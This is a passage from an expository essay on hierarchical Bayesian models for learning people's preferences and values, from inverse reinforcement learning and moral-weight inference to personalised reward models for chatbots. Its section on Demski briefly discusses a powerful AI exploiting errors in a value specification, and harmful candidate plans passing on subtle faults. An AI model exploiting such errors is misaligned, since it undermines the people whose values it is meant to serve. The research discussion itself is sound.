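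Birlutiu and colleagues found that the learned prior clearly outperformed a flat one when they had only a few of the new person's choices. With more choices, the two models' predictions became more alike, as the formula for w suggests. The published accuracy figures cover only the cases where the models disagreed, so the overall improvement was smaller than those figures suggest. For instance, if two models disagree on 20% of pairs and one is right in 70% of those cases, its overall accuracy is only 8 percentage points higher than the other's.

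### Many demonstrators and many tasks

Pooling also works for sequences of actions. In *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011) extended their earlier method to several tasks at once. The tasks may be one person's different goals, or different people's ways of doing the same job. In their first model, φ determines how rewards and β vary across tasks, and φ itself has a hyperprior. The rewards in each task sum to 1 across all states, which fixes the reward scale so that the model can estimate β separately.

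Their simplest algorithm has four steps:

1. Draw a φ from the hyperprior.
2. For each task, draw a reward function and a β from that φ, and calculate how probable they make the observed actions.
3. Multiply these probabilities across the tasks to get a weight for the whole draw.
4. Repeat many times, then take the weighted average of the reward functions drawn for each task.

The tasks share information through the weights. A φ that tends to produce suitable rewards for the first 19 tasks gets more weight, and so more influence on the estimate for the 20th. But step 3 makes the algorithm slow, because a draw has to suit every task at once. If a draw had a one in ten chance of suiting each task independently, it would suit all 20 only once in 10²⁰ attempts on average. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf found this sampler very inefficient when demonstrations were long. They also used a sampler that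 moves step by step, as PolicyWalk does.

Their second model replaces the noisy rationality formula, which they consider hard to justify, with a prior on how far the demonstrator falls short of the best policy. The algorithm samples policies that fit the observed actions. For each policy and each candidate reward function, it calculates the most the demonstrator could lose by following that policy instead of the best one. It then assigns higher probability to reward functions that make this loss small.

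If the number of candidate reward functions is finite, Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf can bound the error from sampling a limited number of policies. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.95, total reward can range from 0 to 20, and their bound on the expected error is about 0.7 for 10,000 sampled policies.

Some of their tests used a simulated chain of states. In a five-state version with a single task, the second model consistently did better than an imitator that copied the demonstrator, while the first model's simplest algorithm converged slowly. In another test, they divided ten demonstrations among one, two, five or ten tasks, and the hierarchical model's advantage over the imitator grew with the number of tasks.

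They also generated random environments in which each task had its own rewards and a single demonstration of 50 steps. The flat model assumed that all the demonstrations shared one reward function. As the number of tasks grew, its policies slowly got worse, while the hierarchical model's improved. With 20 tasks, both models outperformed the demonstrators, the hierarchical model by a larger margin.

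This is good evidence against treating everyone as identical, but weaker evidence that pooling beats learning each task separately, because the flat model didn't learn tasks separately. The random tasks also came from the kind of hierarchical distribution that the new model assumes, so the comparison favoured the new model.

*Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) also addresses the problem of averaging over different people. If one demonstrator always goes to the apples and another to the bananas, a single reward function fitted to both may wrongly imply that each likes the two fruits equally. The paper instead sorts demonstrators into types without fixing the number of types in advance. It uses a Dirichlet process, a prior under which a new demonstrator is more likely to join a larger type but always has some chance of starting a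 new one. For example, if six demonstrators belong to one type and three to another, a typical setting gives the tenth a 60% chance of joining the first type, 30% of joining the second and 10% of starting a third.

On a simulated grid of 100 squares with three true types, the algorithm found the right number of types in every run. It was much less reliable at assigning individuals to types, because different types often behaved alike. Its assignments scored between 0.48 and 0.58 on an index where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

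The same idea can apply within one person. According to *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits* (2025), one of the field's most notable recent advances is explaining an agent's behaviour by several hidden intentions instead of one.

### Inferring moral weights

*Learning a commonsense moral theory* (Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2017) uses the second added level to explain how a child could learn moral values from other people's behaviour. In the model, θ is a set of weights on six principles, which concern oneself, one's family, one's own group, everyone, people with whom one has a mutual relationship, and members of a wider cooperative community. A person's utility is her own welfare times her weight on herself, plus other people's welfare times the remaining weight. In the second term, each person's welfare is weighted by the sum of the weights on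 the principles that apply to them.

A woman might put weights of 0.6 on herself, 0.2 on family, 0.1 on her own group and 0.1 on everyone. Her cousin, who belongs to her group, counts for 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.4. If she gives up 10 units of welfare so that he gains b, her utility changes by −0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0.4 × b, so she should make the sacrifice if b is more than 37.5. For a stranger outside her group, b would have to be more than 150. Someone who sees her make the sacrifice when her cousin would gain 50, but not when a stranger would, learns something about her weights.

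The learner assumes that each person's weights come from a normal distribution around their group's norm, and infers the norm and the individual weights together. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested this on a simulated society of 20 agents in two groups. The learner saw up to 2,000 noisily rational decisions, mostly by its own family and group. It quickly inferred their weights but remained quite uncertain about the other group, because each group had its own norm and learning one revealed little about the other.

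Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' results all come from simulations, not from measurements of people. The simulated learner also had an advantage over real children, because it knew exactly how much welfare each person stood to gain or lose, in units that were the same for everyone. A real observer would have to infer these amounts too.

*Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) addresses part of this problem by using behaviour from several groups to infer both what agents want for themselves and how much they care about others. Seeing the same person with different companions can help separate the two. A man who brings bananas to lunch with a banana lover may like them himself or may be generous. If he brings apples when he eats with an apple lover, generosity becomes more likely.

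Learners who have inferred other people's weights still need to work out which weights to adopt themselves. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues propose that learners move their weights towards those of people they value, and also adjust their weights to fit their feelings about particular people. For example, a father who has looked down on gay people may come to value strangers more equally after learning that his own child is gay.

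In the simulations, the first process mostly passed on or blended existing values. When both processes operated and a quarter of the agents in each generation became attached to someone at random, impartial principles became dominant within three generations. When agents mostly became attached to people they already met often, this took about ten generations. These numbers follow from the model's assumptions and are not estimates of how fast real societies change.

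*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) applied a similar model to real people's answers on the Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors whom a self-driving car should save when its brakes fail. The utility of an outcome is a weighted sum of 18 features, such as how many of those saved are old or were crossing on a red light. Each respondent's weights come from a distribution shared by the group. The distribution includes correlations between weights, so learning that someone strongly favours saving infants can raise the estimate of how much she favours saving pregnant women.

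Kim and colleagues took samples of 4 to 128 respondents, trained models on each person's first eight answers, and predicted the other five. As the samples grew, predictions improved for the hierarchical model and for two simpler models that gave everyone the same weights. A model that learned each person's weights separately did not improve, because other people's answers had no effect on its estimates. This test uses real people's answers and includes the comparison with separate learning that the random tasks lacked.

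The answers are still choices in hypothetical dilemmas, made by people who chose to visit a website, and predicting them is preference learning. Eight answers are also too few to determine 18 weights, so much of the information has to come from the group. If a woman disagrees with most of her group about whether to save the old or the young, and none of her eight scenarios involves age, the model will probably predict that she agrees with the group.

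## How many levels are enough

An observer who is unsure about φ may also be unsure about the distribution that φ comes from, and about the distribution above that. Each new level takes effort to specify and compute. When she is studying only one person, she usually needs only the first.

### One person

Suppose φ affects what a woman does only through her θ. If she loves bananas, her behaviour is the same whether or not the rest of her office loves them too. The observer can then average over φ before she sees any data:

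p(θ) = ∫ p(θ|φ) p(φ) dφ.

To update, she multiplies this prior by the likelihood P(y|θ), which doesn't contain φ. She therefore gets the same posterior for θ whether she keeps φ in the model or averages it out first. She also makes the same decisions, as long as their results depend on θ and not on φ itself. More data don't change this, because a thousand choices by one woman still reflect one θ. Cozzi (2010), in *Hierarchical Models and Information Measures*, writes out the general case, in which any number of levels reduces to a single prior.

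For example, let θ₁ stand for preferring bananas. Under φ₁, 90% of people prefer them, and under φ₂ only 30% do. If φ₁ and φ₂ are equally likely, the chance that a given woman prefers bananas is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6. An observer who starts from 60% without considering φ will agree with one who models both levels, whatever the woman chooses.

A third level changes nothing either. If the observer thinks the probability of φ₁ is equally likely to be 0.7 or 0.3, the average is still 0.5 and the woman's chance is still 0.6.

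The observer has to average whole distributions, not just φ. Suppose the standard deviation of people's liking for spicy food is either 1 or 3, with equal chance. The average variance is 5, but a normal distribution with that variance would be the wrong replacement. It gives a 0.7% chance that someone's taste is more than 6 units from the mean, while the correct average of the two distributions gives 2.3%. An observer may want to keep the extra level even for one person, because two normal distributions are easier to write down and think about than their mixture, which isn't normal.

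### Two people

Now suppose the observer wants to predict the preferences of two women from the same office. The chance that both prefer bananas is 0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.3² = 0.45. If the observer had replaced φ with its average, 0.6, and treated the women as independent, she would have got 0.6² = 0.36.

The difference affects what she learns. If she finds out that the first woman prefers bananas, the probability of φ₁ rises from 50% to 75%. The chance that the second woman prefers bananas is then 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3, or 75%. Under the averaged model it would stay at 60%.

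The gap between 0.45 and 0.36 is 0.09, which is the variance of the banana share across the two values of φ. Each share is 0.3 from the average, and 0.3² = 0.09. If the two shares were 61% and 59%, the gap would be 0.0001, and knowing the first woman's tastes would give us almost no help in predicting the second's.

A level is therefore worth keeping only if at least two draws come from it, since only its average matters for a single draw. With two or more, the level links the draws, so evidence about one is evidence about the others. The observer must also be unsure about the level, and the draws must differ enough from one value of φ to another for the link to be worth modelling.

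The draws can also come from one person. A woman's taste in food and her taste in holidays may both depend on how adventurous she is. An observer who sees her order an unfamiliar dish can then learn something about where she would like to travel. The same applies if her tastes vary from day to day, since each day is then a separate draw.

### What a shared level assumes

Even for two people, the observer doesn't have to mention φ. She could write down a table of joint probabilities instead: 0.45 that both women prefer bananas, 0.15 that only the first does, 0.15 that only the second does, and 0.25 that neither does. She would get the same table by averaging over φ. As Brewer (2026) notes in *Bayesian Hierarchical Models and the Maximum Entropy Principle*, the parameters in such a prior usually depend on each other, so learning one gives information about the rest.

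The observer can therefore still collapse the hierarchy when there are many people, but the result is a joint prior for all of them, and copies of one person's prior can't replace it. For 30 people, a table of this joint prior would have more than a billion entries. The hierarchical model generates them all from three numbers: 0.9, 0.3 and the probability of φ₁.

A prior without this dependence can also be much more informative than it looks. In one of Brewer's examples, there are 100 unknown quantities, each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100. If these are 100 people's ratings of bananas, the prior implies that the group's average has a standard deviation of only 2.89 around 50, even though it seems to express complete ignorance. Before meeting anyone, the observer would be 95% sure that the average was between 44 and 56.

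She can avoid this by treating the group's average as uncertain and adding a hyperparameter for it. Brewer uses the principle of maximum entropy to work out what she then assumes. Among the distributions that satisfy a given constraint, this principle selects the one closest to a starting distribution. For a large class of models, including those with normal distributions, it selects the hierarchical prior when the constraint is a particular distribution for some summary of the group. In the normal case, that summary consists of the sum of the quantities and the sum of their squares, which together determine the group's mean and spread.

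An observer who adds a second level to a model of people's tastes is in effect stating her beliefs about the group's average taste and how much people differ. She can check these beliefs by generating imaginary groups from her prior and seeing whether they look plausible. It is much harder to start with a distribution for the average and find the prior that produces it. Brewer notes this difficulty and describes the hyperparameter as a practical way to get close.

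### Many cultures

People are exchangeable to an observer if her probabilities would stay the same after she swapped their names. This is plausible for colleagues she has never met, but less so for people from different cultures. Under *partial* exchangeability, she treats people as interchangeable within each group but not between groups. *The Concept of Exchangeability and its Applications* (Bernardo, 1996) describes how this leads to hierarchical models that combine information from related groups.

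Suppose each country has its own φ, with φ₁ and φ₂ meaning the same as before. If the observer studies only one country, she can average over any levels above φ, because they produce only one φ. If she studies several, a third added level can represent how alike the countries are. Suppose φ₁ countries make up either 80% or 20% of the world's countries, with equal chance. The observer then learns that one woman in the first country prefers bananas.

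| Hypothesis | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The first country has φ₁ | 50% | 75% |
| Another person in the first country prefers bananas | 60% | 75% |
| 80% of countries have φ₁ | 50% | 65% |
| A person in a second country prefers bananas | 60% | 65% |

The last figure would have stayed at 60% without the third level, which makes one woman's tastes evidence about people everywhere, but stronger evidence about people from her own country.

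A fourth level would matter only if the observer compared several collections of countries, such as continents. Eventually she runs out of groups to compare. There is only one world, so unless she has something else to compare it with, she loses nothing by averaging over a distribution of possible worlds.

In practice, fewer levels may be useful. An observer with thousands of people from each of three cultures knows a great deal about each culture but has only three observations of how cultures vary. Her conclusions about a fourth culture will depend heavily on the hyperprior she chose.

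### What data say about higher levels

Prem Goel and Morris DeGroot, the statistician who had earlier developed adaptive utility with Cyert, proved in 1981 that data say no more about a higher level than about the level below it. In Cozzi's statement of the theorem, each level depends only on the one immediately above, and the data x depend only on the lowest. Let π_j(θ_j) be the prior for the parameters at level j and π_j(θ_j|x) the posterior. The amount by which the data change beliefs at that level is

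D_f(j; x) = ∫ π_j(θ_j) f(π_j(θ_j|x) / π_j(θ_j)) dθ_j.

The theorem is that for any convex function f on the positive numbers, D_f(j; x) never increases with j. This holds for every set of data, and so also on average. Choosing f(z) = z log z gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of information.

The proof depends on the chain structure. Once the observer knows θ, she learns nothing more about φ from the data. Applying the probabilities p(φ|θ) to her prior for θ therefore gives her prior for φ, and applying them to her posterior for θ gives her posterior for φ. Because she applies the same probabilities to both, her prior and posterior for φ can't be easier to tell apart than her prior and posterior for θ.

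The office example from the previous section shows how quickly the information can shrink. Ann took a banana, and we can add levels for her company and its industry. Every hypothesis in the table starts with a probability of 50%, and the alternative to each 80% share is a 20% share.

| Level | Hypothesis | After one banana | Information in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | She is a banana person | 80% | 0.278 |
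| Office | 80% of its staff are banana people | 68% | 0.096 |
| Company | 80% of its offices are like that | 61% | 0.034 |
| Industry | 80% of its companies are like that | 56% | 0.012 |

Each level gets little more than a third as much information as the one below.

This supports stopping early, but less strongly than it may seem. The theorem compares φ with the whole list of people's tastes, not with any one person's. If ten colleagues including Ann each take one banana, the observer gains 0.99 bits of information about the office but only 0.68 bits about Ann. The observer can know a population well while remaining unsure about each person in it, and a shared level is most useful for predicting the next person in that situation.

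Data that contain little information about the top level will also be slow to correct a mistake there. Whether this is a problem depends on how much the mistake affects the levels below.

### Good's answer to Savage

The statistician I. J. Good, who had used hierarchical models since the 1950s, thought that such mistakes usually matter little. In a retrospective paper in *Bayesian Statistics* (Bernardo, DeGroot and colleagues, 1980), he argues that higher levels arise naturally because people are rarely sure of exact probabilities. Someone confident that a probability lies between 0.2 and 0.4 will tend to think it is nearer the middle than the ends, which is already a belief about the probability of a probability.

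Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern Bayesian statistics, considered this idea in 1954 and rejected it. Good reports two objections. The first is the collapse argument, which Savage heard from Max Woodbury. Averaging over the second level gives an ordinary probability, so the person still ends up with a single sharp number. The second is that nothing justifies stopping at two levels, and an infinite series of them would not help.

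Good uses the extra levels to help people arrive at a good number, so he does not regard the first point as an objection. The example of the two women in the office is a stronger reply. The average gives the right probability for each of them separately, but it doesn't determine how much the observer should learn about one from the other.

The philosopher Isaac Levi had joked that Good would go on adding levels "until he gets tired". Good replies that he stops when he guesses that another level would not be worth the effort. He accepts that probabilities become "woollier", or harder to judge precisely, at higher levels, but he thinks this matters less the higher one goes, provided the calculations stay manageable. In the published discussion, DeGroot tentatively agrees and cites his work with Goel. He adds that people sometimes want to know about the higher levels for their own sake, as when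 a man who has measured his own height wants to estimate his grandfather's.

One of Good's own problems shows what a further level can add. Suppose a customer has bought N pieces of fruit of t different kinds, and nᵢ of them were of kind i. A common estimate of the chance that her next purchase is of kind i is

(nᵢ + k)/(N + tk).

The constant k pulls the estimates towards equal shares. The philosopher W. E. Johnson derived this formula, for three or more kinds, by assuming that the estimate for one kind doesn't depend on how the other purchases divide among the other kinds. Good finds this assumption unconvincing. If the other counts are very unequal, the customer probably has strong preferences, so the observer should pull all the estimates less strongly towards equal shares, which putting a hyperprior on k achieves.

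Suppose k is equally likely to be 1 or 10, and the customer has bought two cherries and eight other pieces of fruit. If the others are four apples and four bananas, the probability that k = 10 rises to 74%, and the chance that she buys a cherry next is 28%. If the others are all apples, the probability that k = 10 falls to 12%, and the chance of a cherry is 24%. If k were fixed, the chance of a cherry would be the same in both cases. This example has only one customer, but the shares of three fruits all depend on k, so the rule about draws still holds.

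Other contributors to Bernardo and colleagues' volume were more worried about the top level. Tom Leonard points out that in this problem the data never rule out extremely large values of k, so a small change far out in the hyperprior's tail could greatly change the results. Good replies that only a ridiculous hyperprior would cause this, though he agrees that some popular ways of expressing ignorance about k would destroy the evidence when he compares hypotheses. Melvin Novick warns that flat priors at the final level can produce very poor results. These cases show that an observer can't assume that any prior will do at the top level, though they don't refute Good's view.

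### When another level improves estimates

In *On Quantification of Borrowing of Information in Hierarchical Bayesian Models*, Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Pati (2025) calculate when a shared hyperparameter makes estimates more accurate. Applied to people's tastes, their set-up has d people who each give n ratings with a noise variance of 1. Two models pull each person's average towards a centre, with a strength that depends on the data. The shallower model fixes the centre at 0, while the deeper one treats it as an unknown, η, and estimates it by averaging everyone's ratings.

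The true tastes have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, with the same correlation ρ between every two people. If ρ is 0.5, half of the variance comes from something that everyone shares, so the whole group may well be above or below 0. The deeper model's expected squared error, added up over everyone, is

d/n − (d − 3)/(n[1 + n(1 − ρ)]).

The formula for the shallower model contains an integral. The table gives the results for 20 people with four ratings each.

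| Correlation between people | No pooling | Centre fixed at 0 | Estimated centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 4.10 | 4.15 |
| 0.5 | 5.00 | 3.93 | 3.58 |

Ghosh and colleagues prove that for five or more people there is a single correlation threshold. On average, the deeper model is more accurate above it and the shallower model below it. They put the threshold at roughly 1/(d − 1) when d is large. In this example, their error formulas give a threshold between 0.07 and 0.08.

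The extra hyperparameter thus lowers accuracy by about 1% when people's tastes are unrelated, and reduces the error by about 9% when the correlation is 0.5. This supports Ghosh and colleagues' advice to prefer the deeper model unless the groups are almost independent. If anything, the comparison favours the shallower model, because its fixed centre happens to equal the true mean, and it would do worse with a wrong centre.

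The deeper model can do worse only because its hyperprior is wrong. It treats every value of η as equally likely, although in the simulated world the centre is never far from 0. If an observer's levels matched the way tastes arise, she could not improve her average accuracy by removing one.

The comparison is about which features of a population to treat as unknown, so the result doesn't show that two levels beat one in general. Even the shallower model shares information between people, since it uses everyone's ratings to decide how much to pool. The errors are also totals, so a person with unusual tastes may still be worse off under either model than without pooling.

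### Aversion to ambiguity

The collapse argument assumes that the decision maker treats uncertainty about φ the same way as uncertainty about θ. People who are averse to ambiguity do not, because they dislike being unsure which probabilities apply, in addition to any dislike of risk.

Suppose a man is buying a snack for one colleague. A banana is worth 1 if she prefers bananas and 0 if she doesn't, and a biscuit is worth 0.58 for certain. As before, her chance of preferring bananas is 0.9 under φ₁ and 0.3 under φ₂. The average is 0.6, so if he averages, he should buy the banana.

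An ambiguity-averse buyer might instead take the square root of the expected utility under each φ and then average the results. The banana scores (√0.9 + √0.3)/2 = 0.748 and the biscuit scores √0.58 = 0.762, so he buys the biscuit. But if he knew that exactly 60% of the office preferred bananas, the banana would score √0.6 = 0.775 and he would buy it. Replacing the two levels with their average changes his decision, even though only one colleague is involved.

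In general, this buyer maximises

Σ p(φ) v(E[u|φ]),

where E[u|φ] is the expected utility if φ is true and v is a curve that rises more and more slowly. He can average out φ without changing any of his choices only if v is a straight line.

Good describes a more cautious rule, which he and the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed independently in the early 1950s. It scores each option by its expected result under the least favourable φ. The banana's score is then only 0.3, so the buyer would prefer any biscuit worth more than that.

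In the same volume, F. J. Girón and S. Ríos drop the assumption that people can compare every pair of options. They show that a person who meets their other conditions acts as if she had a set of probability distributions. She prefers one option to another only if it is better under every distribution in the set. If the set contains both φ₁ and φ₂, the banana is better under one and the biscuit under the other, so she has no preference between them. If we averaged the distributions, we would attribute to her a preference she doesn't have.

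The six conditions behind Houlding's theorem rule out all three kinds of decision maker, so anyone who accepts the argument for averaging over θ has no reason to object to averaging over φ. Without those conditions, the division into levels becomes an assumption that affects decisions, because a cautious decision maker will choose differently depending on which uncertainties she puts in φ and which in θ.

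### Learning at every level

The higher levels discussed so far describe how tastes vary. Abram Demski, who works on making AI systems act as people want, is more concerned with levels that describe how to learn about values. Any formula for human values will probably be wrong somewhere, and a powerful system that optimises it may exploit the error. The usual remedy is to have the system learn values from human feedback. But Demski argued in 2020 that the designers then have to specify how the system interprets feedback, which they can also get wrong. If the system learns how to interpret feedback, the designers have to specify how it learns that.

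Demski concludes that the system must learn at every level, so that every part of the specification can be corrected. People can give feedback about only a few levels, so the system must also apply what it learns at one level to others. Demski compares this to learning a language. Children learn correct usage from adults who make mistakes and can't state all the rules, and some eventually speak better than their teachers.

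If the levels were all probability distributions, the collapse argument would apply, and the whole tower would be equivalent to a single prior over people's values and ways of interpreting evidence. If that prior assigned the truth zero probability, the system would never learn it, however many levels the designers had used. Demski accepts that a Bayesian with the right prior could learn without perfect feedback, but thinks the hard part is finding that prior.

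Still, the rule about draws shows what one more level could achieve. Suppose a system has ten hypotheses about what a woman values, each with a probability of 10%. She rejects one because acting on it would mean manipulating her. Ordinary updating raises each of the other nine to about 11%, including one with the same flaw. Demski wants the system to become more suspicious of that hypothesis too. This requires a level above the hypotheses that represents what makes a hypothesis bad, and that level has at least two hypotheses beneath it. The same reasoning doesn't show that the system needs infinitely many levels unless lessons from one level carry over to the next.

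Demski's proposal for reaching all of them builds on a "quantilizer". This is a procedure that chooses at random from, say, the best 5% of a range of fairly safe options. It avoids always taking the top-scoring option, which may score well only because of an error in the scoring. A quantilizer needs a scoring rule, a distribution of safe options and a percentage, and in Demski's version it helps to choose all three:

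1. Start with a distribution of packages. Each contains a possible output, such as a plan, along with a scoring rule, a safe distribution and a percentage.
2. Draw three packages. Take the scoring rule from the first, the safe distribution from the second and the percentage from the third, and use them to select a new package.
3. Repeat this with the new packages until another round would no longer change their distribution.
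4. Draw a package from this final distribution and use its output.

Human feedback changes the system's beliefs about which starting distribution is best. The third step offers a way out of Savage's regress, because at that point another level would make no difference. But it requires many starting packages. Each selected package needs three from the round before, so one output after ten rounds requires 3¹⁰, or 59,049.

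Demski identifies two more serious problems. First, the designers still have to decide in advance how the system changes its beliefs in response to feedback. The system could find better ways to learn values but still interpret people's comments about values as it did before, which is the kind of fixed assumption Demski wanted to remove. Second, harmful packages in the starting distribution could select successors that look harmless but contain subtle faults. The original packages would be gone by the final round, so feedback about the final packages would not count against the original ones. Demski suggests placing beliefs directly on the possible final distributions, but knows of no way to find those without running the packages.

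In a later exchange, Demski also accepted that the system could run on a rigid learning procedure, much as a programmable computer runs on fixed hardware. The aim is then to reduce the number of fixed assumptions rather than eliminate them.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that the requirements are stronger than necessary, because a method of interpreting feedback only has to be good enough to lead to good outcomes. He thinks this is especially likely one level up, where a system that has learned a reasonable idea of what it means to be helpful, or to accept correction, is probably fine. He also doubts that people can give good feedback at very high levels, since they often overlook things in the abstract that would be obvious in a particular case. But he is more sympathetic to another of Demski's aims, that a system should do as well as the limits of human reasoning allow.

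The smoker from the first section is a small test case. As before, an observer starts with even odds and assumes that he buys a packet on 95% of mornings if he values smoking and on 10% if he values quitting. This time she adds a level for her uncertainty about the 10% figure, with a 5% chance that a man who values quitting is addicted and buys on 90% of mornings. After a week of daily purchases, she thinks there is only a 3% chance that he values quitting. She then finds a receipt for a stop-smoking course, which she considers 50 times as likely if he values quitting, and the chance rises to 63%. If she had ruled out addiction, the chance would be below one in 100,000 even after she found the receipt.

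This supports Shah, because a rough second hypothesis about how to interpret behaviour was enough to correct the observer's bad first one. But it worked only because she had thought of addiction. Demski worries about explanations that nobody has thought of, and adding more distributions over the ones already in the model would not supply them. The system would need feedback that could change how it interprets everything people have told it, and Demski's recursive proposal lacks such feedback.

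## Population priors in reward models for language models

Chatbot developers have the same problem as the observer in the office kitchen, but with far more people to learn from. They show someone two answers to the same prompt and record which she prefers. They use many such comparisons to train a reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a score r(x, y).

Training assumes that she chooses by noisy rationality, with the scores as utilities and β = 1. This is the Bradley–Terry model. The loss for each comparison is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the answer she picked. The loss is 0.69 if the two answers score equally, 0.31 if her choice scores one point higher, and 1.31 if it scores one point lower. Training adjusts the network to lower the average loss. The developers then train the chatbot to write answers that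 score highly, or generate several answers to each prompt and keep the best-scoring one.

In the standard version, r doesn't depend on who made the comparison, so a single θ has to fit the whole population.

### One reward function for two groups

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is not an input to the reward model, such as who is choosing or what instructions they follow. For example, a public dataset from Anthropic combines comparisons of how helpful answers are with comparisons of how harmless they are, and a reward model trained on both gets no input indicating which criterion each comparison used.

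In one of their examples, a company trains a chatbot to advise school students on applying to college. Suppose 80% of its users are high-income students, for whom essay tips are worth 1 and information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, is worth 0. For the other 20%, grant information is worth 10 and essay tips are worth 0. If everyone picks the answer that is better for them, essay tips win 80% of the comparisons, and the reward model learns a gap of ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.4, in their favour. But if the two groups' utilities are on the same scale, grant information has an average utility of 2 and essay tips only 0.8. The learned gap would be the same if grant information were worth 1,000 to the low-income students.

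Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, given unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, the pooled model ranks answers by their Borda count. The Borda count is a voting rule that scores each option by the share of people who prefer it to another option, averaged over all the other options.

The Borda count can differ from a majority vote. Suppose the data include four more answers, which high-income students rank below grant information and low-income students rank between grant information and essay tips. Essay tips still beat each of the other five answers in 80% of comparisons. Grant information beats essay tips in only 20%, but it beats the other four every time, for an average of 84%. It now gets the higher reward, although nobody has changed their mind about either answer. High-income students could reverse the result by pretending to like grant information least, which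 would cut its average to 20%. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that pooling can give people an incentive to misreport their preferences.

Their remedy is a reward model that predicts a distribution of scores for each answer. A wide distribution suggests that people or criteria disagree. Penalising answers with wide distributions made the model much less likely to prefer "jailbroken" responses, in which a user has tricked a chatbot into helping with a harmful request. But the distribution describes only the answer, so it can't identify the students who want to hear about the grant.

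### Reward models that adapt to the user

A hierarchical reward model would give each user a separate θ and learn φ from earlier users. Only one of four methods from 2026 does both explicitly. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) learns a prior from all its users. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) trains a network on many users, whose weights represent the population only implicitly. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) and *The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) use fixed priors that contain no information about other people.

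| Method | θ | φ | Evidence about a new user | What the method keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Her position in a space of preferences | Styles learned from all users | An encoder reads her comparisons | An approximate posterior, reduced to one set of weights |
| Sun and colleagues | Her weights on features of an answer | Implicit in the network | The network reads her comparisons alongside the new question | Only a prediction |
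| Hong and colleagues | The chance that one answer beats another | None; a fixed uniform prior | The network reads example comparisons | A distribution for each pair of answers, but none for the person |
| Shen and colleagues | Her weights on 16 to 29 qualities, and a noise level | None; a fixed symmetric prior | A sampler uses her comparisons | A full posterior |

Lee and colleagues score each answer with 8 or 12 base reward functions, for styles such as concise or empathetic, and combine the scores using the user's weights. To find a new user's weights, an encoder turns each of her comparisons into a normal distribution over positions in a 64-dimensional space. Multiplying these distributions gives an estimate of her position in which more informative comparisons count for more. Her weight on each style depends on how close this estimate is to that style's distribution. The prior acts through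 a training penalty that keeps users near the learned styles, whereas Bayes' rule would also multiply it into the estimate.

Oddly, two comparisons that point in opposite directions can leave the estimate as certain as two that agree, because the width of a product of normal distributions depends on their widths and not on their means. The method also reduces the distribution to a single set of weights before predicting, and then allows for disagreement between the styles. If a style with a weight of 75% favours an answer by 2 points and the other style opposes it by 2, the average gap is 1, but the predicted probability is 66% instead of the 73% that a gap of 1 would usually give.

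The table shows accuracy for users who were not in the training data. PAL represents each user as a single point, and LoRe gives each user one fixed set of weights, so neither measures uncertainty about the user.

| Data | New users | Comparisons from each | One shared reward | PAL | LoRe | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, simulated users with very diverse tastes | 1,000 | 9 | 90.5% | 89.3% | 88.6% | 95.1% |
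| TL;DR, summaries of Reddit posts | 20 | 50 | 60.4% | 60.6% | 61.0% | 62.4% |
| PRISM, conversations with chatbots | 623 | 9.6 on average | 60.2% | 60.8% | 59.7% | 61.6% |

On the simulated users, PAL and LoRe did worse than a model that ignored individual differences. For real people, the best method gained only one or two percentage points over that model. Its predicted probabilities improved more. On PRISM, their average gap from the actual frequencies fell from 8.4 percentage points to 2.7.

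Sun and colleagues prove that a simplified version of their network can fail even with unlimited comparisons. The network takes the difference in features between two answers, multiplies it by +1 or −1 according to which one the user picked, averages the results and applies a fixed linear map. Suppose there is one feature and the difference is always 1. For a user whose preference has strength θ, the average is then tanh(θ/2), which is 0.46 when θ = 1 and 0.96 when θ = 4. The average only about doubles when the preference becomes four times as strong, so a map that is right for the first user gives an estimate of 2.1 for the second instead of 4. The network then predicts that the second user picks her favourite 89% of the time, while the true figure is 98%.

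They conclude that adapting to unseen users from choices alone is "fundamentally impossible", which is a stronger claim than the theorem supports. In this example, the average determines θ exactly, and an observer who knows the noisy rationality formula can solve for θ, so the obstacle is the linear map.

They solve this by also recording response times. They assume a drift-diffusion model, in which evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold. Under this model, if choices are coded as +1 or −1, the average choice divided by the average response time is exactly twice the utility gap. Response times are informative about scale only if something links utility to seconds, and the model provides that link. However, the averages are taken over many people who all have the same θ.

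In simulations, GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, predicted 69% of choices by users unlike those in its training data, and 88% with response times. Sun and colleagues also used real choices by 42 people between options that each gave them one of two foods at random. After 16 comparisons from new people, response times raised accuracy from 63.1% to 70.5%. After four, they raised it only from 58.1% to 60.5%.

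### Is a posterior worth keeping?

Shen and colleagues start with a library of language models, each trained to do well on one quality of a radiology summary, an image caption or a story. They sample from the posterior over a user's weights on these qualities and blend the models in proportion to the posterior mean. Their users were mostly language models playing characters. After making 100 comparisons each, the characters preferred the personalised blend to an equal blend in 92%, 77% and 64% of decided cases on the three tasks.

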